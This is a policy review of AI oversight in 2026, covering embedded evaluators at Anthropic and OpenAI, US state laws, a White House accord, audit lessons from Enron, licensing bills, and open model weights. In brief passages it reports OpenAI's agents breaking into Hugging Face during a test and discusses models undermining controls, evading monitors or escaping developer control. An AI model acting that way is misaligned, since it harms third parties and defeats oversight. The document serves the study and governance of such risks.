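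Ten days later, Anthropic announced terms close to its pledge. Six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, received company laptops, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the main conditions:

- METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the model's architecture.
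- Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices.
- Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may dispute them in public without revealing what they cover.

An examiner's right to dispute redactions is valuable because it lets readers know that something was withheld and whether the examiner considers that justified. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

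Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR has reached the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less access than METR but similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in this tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says that newer evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to establish a relationship with the company. The tiers also give evaluators who want to move up a reason to avoid displeasing Anthropic.

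Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR has similar daily access but less authority, because bank examiners work for a public agency with legal powers over the bank, while METR stays at Anthropic's invitation. METR's team is also smaller. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He says that banks get whole teams with rotating staff, and that six researchers will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

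An earlier investigation at OpenAI supports Krell's worry. After the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they wrote in their report that these agents had far worse judgement than human researchers.

### OpenAI's four pilots

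OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI behaviour, and gave each a separate task.

Apollo Research has the broadest remit of the four. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them. The team will look at training, evaluations and OpenAI's internal use of the models, and test whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful results. Goodfire will study models' inner workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

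Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI keeps much of the control. It approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. It can also ask Transluce to redact confidential information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

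That restriction on internal models hides from the public the systems that only an embedded evaluator could have examined. The full findings will still go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers can therefore discount a weak assessment, but they still won't have the missing evidence.

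Apollo faces a different obstacle when it talks to staff. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Apollo's team may hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, unless Apollo involves the company first. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so. The rule guards against rumours and mistakes, but it also gives management advance notice of what staff have disclosed.

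Employees may already have become more cautious. In October OpenAI fired three people, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason for the firings, employees who fear dismissal are less likely to volunteer concerns.

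OpenAI's defenders can point out that assessors see things outsiders normally don't. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists intermediate model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI also says that the industry has no standards for embedded assessment yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four pilots as credible work but says they don't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the question about developer control that most needs an outside answer. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a company under investigation shouldn't have the final say over so much of what investigators see.

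Even Anthropic's better terms depend on a voluntary agreement, so evaluators may still fear losing access if they write an unflattering report, as Bommasani and colleagues warned.

### State disclosure and audit laws

American states have started to replace some of these promises with legal duties. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The law also gives the public a way to report serious incidents to the state, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. It concerns catastrophic risk, which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* summarises as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

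New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which is now law, goes further. From 2028 it requires annual independent audits of compliance, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. In June 2026, while the bill awaited the governor's signature, the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* described it as building on the California and New York laws.

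| Law | In force | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Similar disclosure, plus a yearly independent audit |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. It argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, but that a disclosure law can hold each developer to its own safety commitments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

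As Brundage and colleagues point out, a published framework tells the public what a company has promised, but outsiders can't see whether it kept the promise. The Illinois audits address this gap, but a compliance audit can't make up for a weak framework, since a company that promises little can easily comply. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge a developer's practices against regulations and the best work in the industry as well as the developer's own policies.

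Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, were meant to build up the auditing profession. SB 813 proposed that the state recognise private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm. If developers could choose among several bodies, however, the most lenient might attract the most business. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct.

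Tam notes that bills in Congress would also require independent audits, but none has become law. Some would rely on verification organisations, which are government-recognised private bodies that check developers against a standard.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its text, in which each company agrees to four layers of control:

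1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from accessing other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from both the internal team and the outside examiner.

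The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on dates. CNA reports that by 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for these controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

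The accord commits companies that had made no such pledge, including Meta and xAI, to an outside assessment. The results go to directors, who can overrule the managers in charge of a release. But each company picks its own auditor, and none of the four commitments requires it to publish the findings. The text also does not define how much an auditor must see. OpenAI has already said that its November pilots support its commitments under the accord, so a company can count an assessment with narrow access towards its commitments.

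President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories announced no way to enforce it. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that the accord's controls do not appear to apply to the rest of the industry. The text leaves open the possibility of making the four steps law later. A company that misses the December deadline will mainly face embarrassment.

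### The lesson of financial auditing

Like AI evaluators, financial auditors have to report honestly on the companies that pay them, and they can fail to. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen therefore risked losing the consulting income as well as the audit if it challenged Enron. It approved accounts that concealed large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

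Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act did not stop companies from paying their auditors, but it changed the conditions around the payment:

- It banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit.
- It gave the choice and payment of the auditor to independent board members, so that managers no longer control them.
- It required the leading partners on an audit to rotate every five years.
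- It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them.

These rules work because the law already requires public companies to have their accounts audited, so a company that dismisses a strict auditor has to hire another.

AI auditing has only fragments of this system. The clearest gap concerns evaluators' other business with the companies they assess. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead it. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have significant other business with the companies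 they assess. In finance, the ban on consulting addresses this conflict. There is a related concern about Goodfire, which OpenAI considered buying for more than $5 billion, according to a report cited by thezvi.

An evaluator that refuses payment from the developer, as Transluce has done for its OpenAI pilot, avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But it then depends on donors, and donations may not fund enough examiners for several large developers. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay. An independent body could pay auditors from a levy on all developers, so that the industry would bear the cost but no company would control its auditor's pay. The PCAOB already raises most of its own budget through a levy on public companies.

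The accord's board committees resemble one part of the 2002 reform, but none of the accord's four commitments lets the committees choose the auditor. OpenAI's rules for assessors include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but OpenAI wrote them itself. AI auditing has no equivalent of the PCAOB, though Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, with standards subject to government approval.

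Such a body would still need a standard to enforce. Accountants check records of past transactions against rules their profession has developed over decades, whereas AI auditors have to judge what a model might do in untested situations, using methods that are still experimental. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, conceded that the field lacks good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together. Models also change so often that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change.

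Companies and evaluators also disagree about what a standard should require. METR has proposed private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions. OpenAI's principles give the developer time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it may delay a report until after the release decision it should have informed. The accord leaves the companies to set further standards in meetings with each other.

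Transluce will use AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. The standard can help readers compare how independent two assessments were. It does not specify how safe a model must be to pass, so two honest auditors could still reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

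## Licensing and state power to block a release

An auditor can report that a model is unsafe, but the developer still decides whether to release it. Under licensing, a public authority would have to approve the release first. As of early December 2026, no US federal law required such approval, but members of Congress had proposed several bills that would require it or let the government stop a release.

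### The case for state permission

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), whose authors included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, bases its case for regulation on three problems with frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Developers can't reliably prevent people from misusing a deployed model. Capabilities also spread quickly, because others can steal, copy or reproduce a model.

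A regulator that waits for harm may act too late, because by the time someone discovers a dangerous capability, criminals may already have a copy of the model or know how to get round its safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues recommend safety standards, a way to enforce them, and registration and reporting so that regulators know what companies are building. They treat licensing as one possible form of enforcement and would reserve it for the riskiest activities, where weaker methods look inadequate.

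Later advocates also argue that competition discourages voluntary safety work. In October 2026 Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, said that the industry faced "too much of a collective action problem" to police itself, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that delays a model for three months of safety work may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A law that requires the same work from both removes that disadvantage.

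This is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't show that each model should need state approval. A law could require every developer to run the same tests and still let developers decide whether to release their models. The case for requiring approval depends on how harmful and irreversible a mistake would be, so it is strongest for open weights, which nobody can recall after release.

The state may also be a better judge of acceptable risk, because a developer earns the revenue from a release while other people bear much of the harm. A coalition letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged Senate leaders to have the government, not the companies, set mandatory safety standards. The signatories, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, argue that voluntary transparency extends only as far as the companies allow. Third Way's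 *Check Before Launch* proposes that CAISI, the federal testing body, could hold back models with unacceptably high risks and let safer ones through.

A licensing law could also make government intervention more predictable. The Center for American Progress argues that the executive branch was already approving releases in practice by July 2026. In August, five senators wrote that a rigorous and predictable process needs a basis in statute so that companies and their customers understand the rules (Senator Gillibrand's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). On this view, the government will intervene with or without a law, and Congress is choosing whether it follows written rules or improvises.

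### The parts of a licensing rule

A licensing rule has to specify whom it covers, what triggers a review, what standard the model must meet, who decides, how long the decision may take, and how a company can appeal or lose its approval. Any one of these choices can make a bill weak even if it sounds strict.

Lawmakers want to cover only the most capable models, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists. Many bills therefore use the amount of computation in training as a proxy. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. The total includes later substantial modifications as well as the original training, so a developer can't avoid the rule by training a smaller model and then extending it.

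A fixed threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to get more capability from the same computation. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, used the same threshold but would have required the Commerce Secretary to recommend changes to its definition at least every two years.

A law could also use a company's finances to decide whether to cover it. In June 2026, Anthropic published a framework for legislation that would apply only to developers of very large models. To be covered, a developer must also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A company with $100 million in revenue and an $800 million research budget would be exempt regardless of how dangerous its model was.

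The review could begin before training, internal use or release, or after a major change or incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, shows how a narrow trigger can exclude the event lawmakers have in mind. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the bill covers only systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

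The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, defines catastrophic risk to include a model evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information already available elsewhere in a similar form and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. These exclusions keep the government from blaming a model for dangers that would exist without it, but they require the regulator to estimate how much danger the model adds.

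An agency, a private body or a court can decide whether to block a release. Third Way considers CAISI the straightforward choice, with independent verification organisations as the alternative. Commenting on another proposal for CAISI to review models before release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testing might be faster and more independent than creating a private testing industry.

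A deadline for licensing decisions matters less than what happens when the agency misses it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed agency will let models through unexamined, but if it counts as refusal, the agency can keep a safe model off the market by not acting.

A company also needs a way to challenge a refusal, preferably before judges or experts who did not make the original decision. The authority needs to be able to withdraw approval when new dangers appear, although withdrawal does little about weights that people have already downloaded.

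### Approval before release and the power to stop one

Under an approval rule, a developer must show that a model is safe enough to get government approval before releasing it. If the government has only a power to stop releases, the developer can release the model unless the government shows that it is too dangerous. Both can keep a model off the market, but when the evidence is incomplete, as it usually is for a new model, an approval rule blocks the release, whereas a power to stop allows it.

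Requiring approval before release will delay some harmless models, along with their benefits, while a power to stop releases will let through some dangerous models because nobody could prove the danger in time.

A power to block a release also depends on the government learning of the danger beforehand. The developer knows the model best but has little reason to volunteer bad news, so the law has to require advance notice, test results or access for examiners. Otherwise, officials may first learn of a problem from news reports. A law that requires all three and gives the agency enough time to test can come close to an approval rule in practice.

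Another weakness of emergency powers, according to Bureau of AI's blog post *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, is that they depend on somebody recognising an imminent catastrophe. The post asks what evidence would trigger a shutdown, who could order one and whether anyone has tested the procedure.

### One model under four proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress in early December 2026: Schiff's MONITOR Act, a draft of the SAFE AI Act from three House members, and a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic has also shared a draft bill with members of Congress.

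To compare the proposals, suppose an American company with $2 billion a year in AI revenue has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to offer it to the public as a service. The model can find unknown software flaws and write code that exploits them. Filters block most requests for such help, and the company considers the filters good enough. An outside evaluator gets past them after two days but can't say how many criminals could do the same or how much damage they would cause. Assume that each proposal covers the company and has fully taken effect.

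| Proposal | Who examines the model | Rule on release | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Needs approval | The model waits, probably until the company improves its filters |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block it | Depends on how strong the standards require filters to be |
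| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards; the government can block a dangerous model | Release, unless officials decide to act on the evaluator's finding |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Allowed unless a federal judge halts it | Release |

Under the MONITOR Act, a company could not release a frontier model without approval, so an evaluator's doubts would count against release. Hashim and colleagues call the bill a full licensing regime. Evaluators would work for independent verification organisations, so the quality of decisions would depend heavily on these private bodies, most of which don't exist yet.

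The SAFE AI Act would put government examiners inside the company to test the model before internal use and again before release. The examiners would have discovered the weak filters earlier than an evaluator who arrives just before launch. The model would have to meet government standards, and if these were specific enough, the company would know the requirements in advance. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give the company a reason to fix the filters even if the standards didn't require it.

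The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills. Officials would learn about the weak filters but would have no binding federal standard for judging them. The July version would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Two days of work by a skilled evaluator would be weak evidence of such a risk.

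Anthropic's draft sets the highest bar for blocking a release. According to Baker Botts, the government could block a model only if it foreseeably threatened, in the near term, to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. If such a risk was imminent, evaluators would report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The imagined model poses a kind of danger the draft covers, but the evaluator can't estimate the damage, so the department would struggle to persuade a judge.

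If the evaluator had instead shown that a beginner could use the model to shut down a hospital network across several states, all four proposals would probably keep it from the public. The proposals differ most on models that are worrying but not proven dangerous. Most of the difficult release decisions are likely to involve such models, because few companies would knowingly release one with an obvious and catastrophic fault.

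The court requirement in Anthropic's draft would protect developers from arbitrary orders. The draft would also bar all other federal agencies from suspending a model. Anthropic has a direct interest in this limit, since a government directive interrupted access to its own models in June. But a judge deciding within days would also depend on experts from the two sides, and the public would bear the risk if the government took too long to prepare its case.

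In an outline published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for risk assessments before companies train or internally use advanced models, and for government authority to block models found unsafe. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

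The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is timing. Its emergency powers would be available almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in about two months, so the first standards could arrive several model generations late. Congress can sometimes write bills faster than that. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the original FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks.

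### Prospects in Congress

No one knows whether any of these proposals will become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Those majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan bills. Of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor.

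The proposals also differ on whether to override state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The three December bills would leave stronger state laws in place. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Under such a law, a company could satisfy the federal regulator and still break the law in a stricter state.

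### Licensing the company, and banning the product

A state can also license the company instead of each model. Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed this in October 2026 with the National AI Charter Act, a legislative framework based on the supervision of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes its main terms:

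- Congress itself would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, while a new federal authority would approve smaller ones.
- Companies would need fresh approval every ten years.
- High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release.
- A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both.
- Boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate.

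A charter lets the state judge how a company behaves over several years, which a test of one model cannot show. However, the framework doesn't define an "AI company", so it is unclear how many businesses would need a charter. Requiring Congress to approve large companies individually would also expose every decision to lobbying and party politics.

The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, but not to get approval before releasing them. The Homeland Security Department could order a shutdown after an incident, and a company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day. The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If the law treated each new model as a separate system, a new model would be exempt at launch because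 it would have no earlier revenue.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban "superintelligence", which their summary defines broadly enough to include systems that match human cognitive abilities. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that companies would also have to suspend work on other advanced AI until a new federal department set safety requirements. A licensing authority can approve a model when the evidence improves, but only a new law could lift a permanent ban. The ban would still need a legal test for when a model becomes superintelligent.

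### Supervision in the EU and registration in China

The European Union supervises frontier models but doesn't require approval before release. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

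Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the EU the imagined model could therefore launch on schedule, and the Commission could order changes after examining the filters. For a hosted service, this works if officials act before anyone does serious harm.

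Under interim rules that took effect in August 2023, China requires providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. These requirements apply mainly to services offered to the public. In practice, companies must meet them before opening a chatbot to the Chinese public, so registration works much like a licence.

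The two systems also address different dangers. China's rules require AI services to follow the state's restrictions on political content, as well as rules on matters such as discrimination and privacy. This review does little to establish whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The rules also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. China's system shows that a state can require registration before launch across a large industry, but it provides little evidence about how well a regulator can judge catastrophic risks.

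### Disagreement over the safety standard

A licensing authority needs a standard for refusing a model, and experts haven't agreed on one. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, says that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he argues for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results, instead of fixed rules. The problem may be getting worse. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and their behaviour is harder to explain.

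Supporters of licensing can reply that somebody has to decide whether to release a model, and developers already do so with the same imperfect tests, against thresholds they wrote themselves. A regulator could start with those thresholds, hold every company to the strictest of them, and revise them as testing improves. Freedman's market would also need a standard for verifiers to check against.

The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a state needs better reasons than a company does. A government that forbids a product on a hunch is acting arbitrarily, even though a company can delay its own product on one. A vague standard lets officials favour friends or punish critics, but a precise one may miss dangers nobody had foreseen. This favours starting with biological weapons and cyberattacks, where examiners can at least compare a model's abilities with those of human experts.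 A general power to reject "unsafe" models would be much harder to apply fairly.

The authority must also have enough people and equipment. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that a release requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. An overworked agency would delay models needlessly or approve them after a superficial check.

### The effect on competition

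Licensing could protect the companies that already lead the market. Compliance costs roughly the same for large and small developers, so it takes a bigger share of a small developer's budget. Delay also hurts newcomers more, because an established company can keep selling its older models while it waits. Established companies also have the staff and contacts to influence the licensing standard, and Anthropic has already drafted a bill. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warn about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator.

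Thresholds would reduce the burden of licensing on small companies. A company that can spend more than $100 million on computing for one model can probably afford a safety review, and most start-ups would never need one. The government could reduce the burden further by paying for the safety tests and committing to a deadline. However, a small company's model may be as dangerous as a large company's. Anthropic's proposed revenue and spending thresholds would protect small competitors but would leave some capable models outside the rules.

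Nobody has good evidence on how much licensing would affect competition, because the United States has never licensed frontier models by statute. The effect would also depend on how the law is designed. Jayapal's charter would separate AI developers from cloud companies, which could open the market. But it would also require Congress to approve any AI company worth $1 billion, a valuation that a promising start-up can reach long before it competes with OpenAI.

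### Foreign and open-weight developers

An American licensing authority has limited power over a company in China that publishes its model weights online. Strict rules could also push American users towards unlicensed foreign models and take business away from American companies.

A law can apply to foreign companies that want American customers. The 2024 Senate bill covered models accessible to users in the United States, wherever the developer was based. The FRONTIER Act covers developers in interstate or foreign commerce. A government could fine a foreign company's American subsidiary, stop American cloud companies from hosting its model, or block its sales to businesses. Large banks and hospitals would probably comply. These measures would not stop a criminal or a hobbyist from downloading the model from a server abroad.

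Without an international agreement, each country can license what companies offer in its own market but can't control what developers release elsewhere. An agreement would narrow this gap, but countries are not close to reaching one. CSIS notes that international meetings on AI have moved away from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

Licensing can still be useful if the most dangerous models come from companies the state can regulate. The leading models in early 2026 were closed and mostly American, so the US could keep a new capability from the public by refusing a license, which would give defenders time to prepare before open models caught up. If open models were already as capable, the refusal would mostly affect people who obey the law.

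## Open release of model weights

A licensing authority can do little about weights that a foreign developer has already published. Supporters of open release don't see this as a problem, because they want no one to control access to most models. They accept that people will use downloaded models for purposes the developer dislikes, and argue that the public gains more from this freedom than it loses.

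Two papers set out the main arguments. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes the benefits of openness and proposes a way to measure its risks. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) accepts openness for most models but argues that some future ones may be too dangerous to publish.

### The case for open weights

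Open weights let researchers, without the developer's permission, study a model's internal calculations, train it further and repeat an experiment years later. A researcher who relies on a hosted model may lose access after an unwelcome finding, and the developer may change or retire the model before anyone can check the result. Developers could offer similar access on their own servers, as Shevlane proposed, but they would choose who studies their models.

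Open weights also increase competition. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Inc. Russia notes that businesses could run R1 on their own machines, and cloud companies could offer it without DeepSeek's involvement. A customer who dislikes one host's prices can switch to another and keep the same model.

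The evidence for wider economic gains is indirect. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier (cited in Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). It also saw a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. These figures don't show what the projects are worth, and few studies measure the economic effect of advanced open-weight models. Training such a model remains expensive, so open weights probably increase competition more in adapting and hosting models than in creating them.

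Privacy is another argument for releasing weights. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to a technology company. It can also keep using the model if the developer changes its terms or refuses a request. Hugging Face benefited from this when it defended itself with an open Chinese model.

Governments have a similar interest in self-reliance, especially in countries that have no frontier developer. A foreign company or its government can cut off a hosted service, but a downloaded model keeps working. Many Chinese developers themselves started with a foreign open-weight model, Meta's Llama, before DeepSeek's R1 showed what a Chinese laboratory could do, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Many Russian companies now adapt Chinese models in the same way, according to the Russian newspaper АиФ's article *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*.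 But a download secures only the current version, so a country that can't train its own models will gradually fall behind if foreign developers stop releasing weights.

Supporters also want to reduce the power of a few companies. The developer of a closed model decides what it will refuse to do for every user in every country. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights spread this decision among many people, who can adapt a model to their own language, laws and values. Criminals can use the same freedom to remove all of a model's refusals.

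### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues argue that it isn't enough to show that an open model could help someone do harm, because a search engine or an older model might help just as much. They look at marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing tools and models already make possible. Their method has six steps, and one of their own examples, the automated discovery of software flaws, shows how it works:

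1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how. Here, criminals download a model, use it to search popular software for unknown flaws, and break into computers before the maintainers can publish a fix.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the release. Attackers already have skilled people, older open models and fuzzers, which are programs that feed software random inputs until it crashes.
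3. Identify the existing defences. Maintainers search their own code with the same tools, companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and many devices install updates automatically.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. An experimenter could give one group the new model without its safeguards and a similar group only the tools from step 2, then count the exploitable flaws that each group finds.
5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with the added risk. If maintainers can run the model first and fix what it finds, much of the risk disappears, but hospital equipment that rarely gets updates stays exposed.
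6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The result may depend, for example, on whether criminals can afford the hardware or know how to turn a flaw into an attack.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of attackers using open models to find software flaws to be low. They knew of no evidence that attackers had done so successfully, and defenders could use the same tools.

That judgement would not apply to an open model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used to find thousands of previously unknown flaws within weeks. Publishing such a model would help the criminals in the example a great deal if no other open model matched it, but would add little if several equally capable models were already available for download. Marginal risk therefore depends on when a developer publishes a model as well as what it can do.

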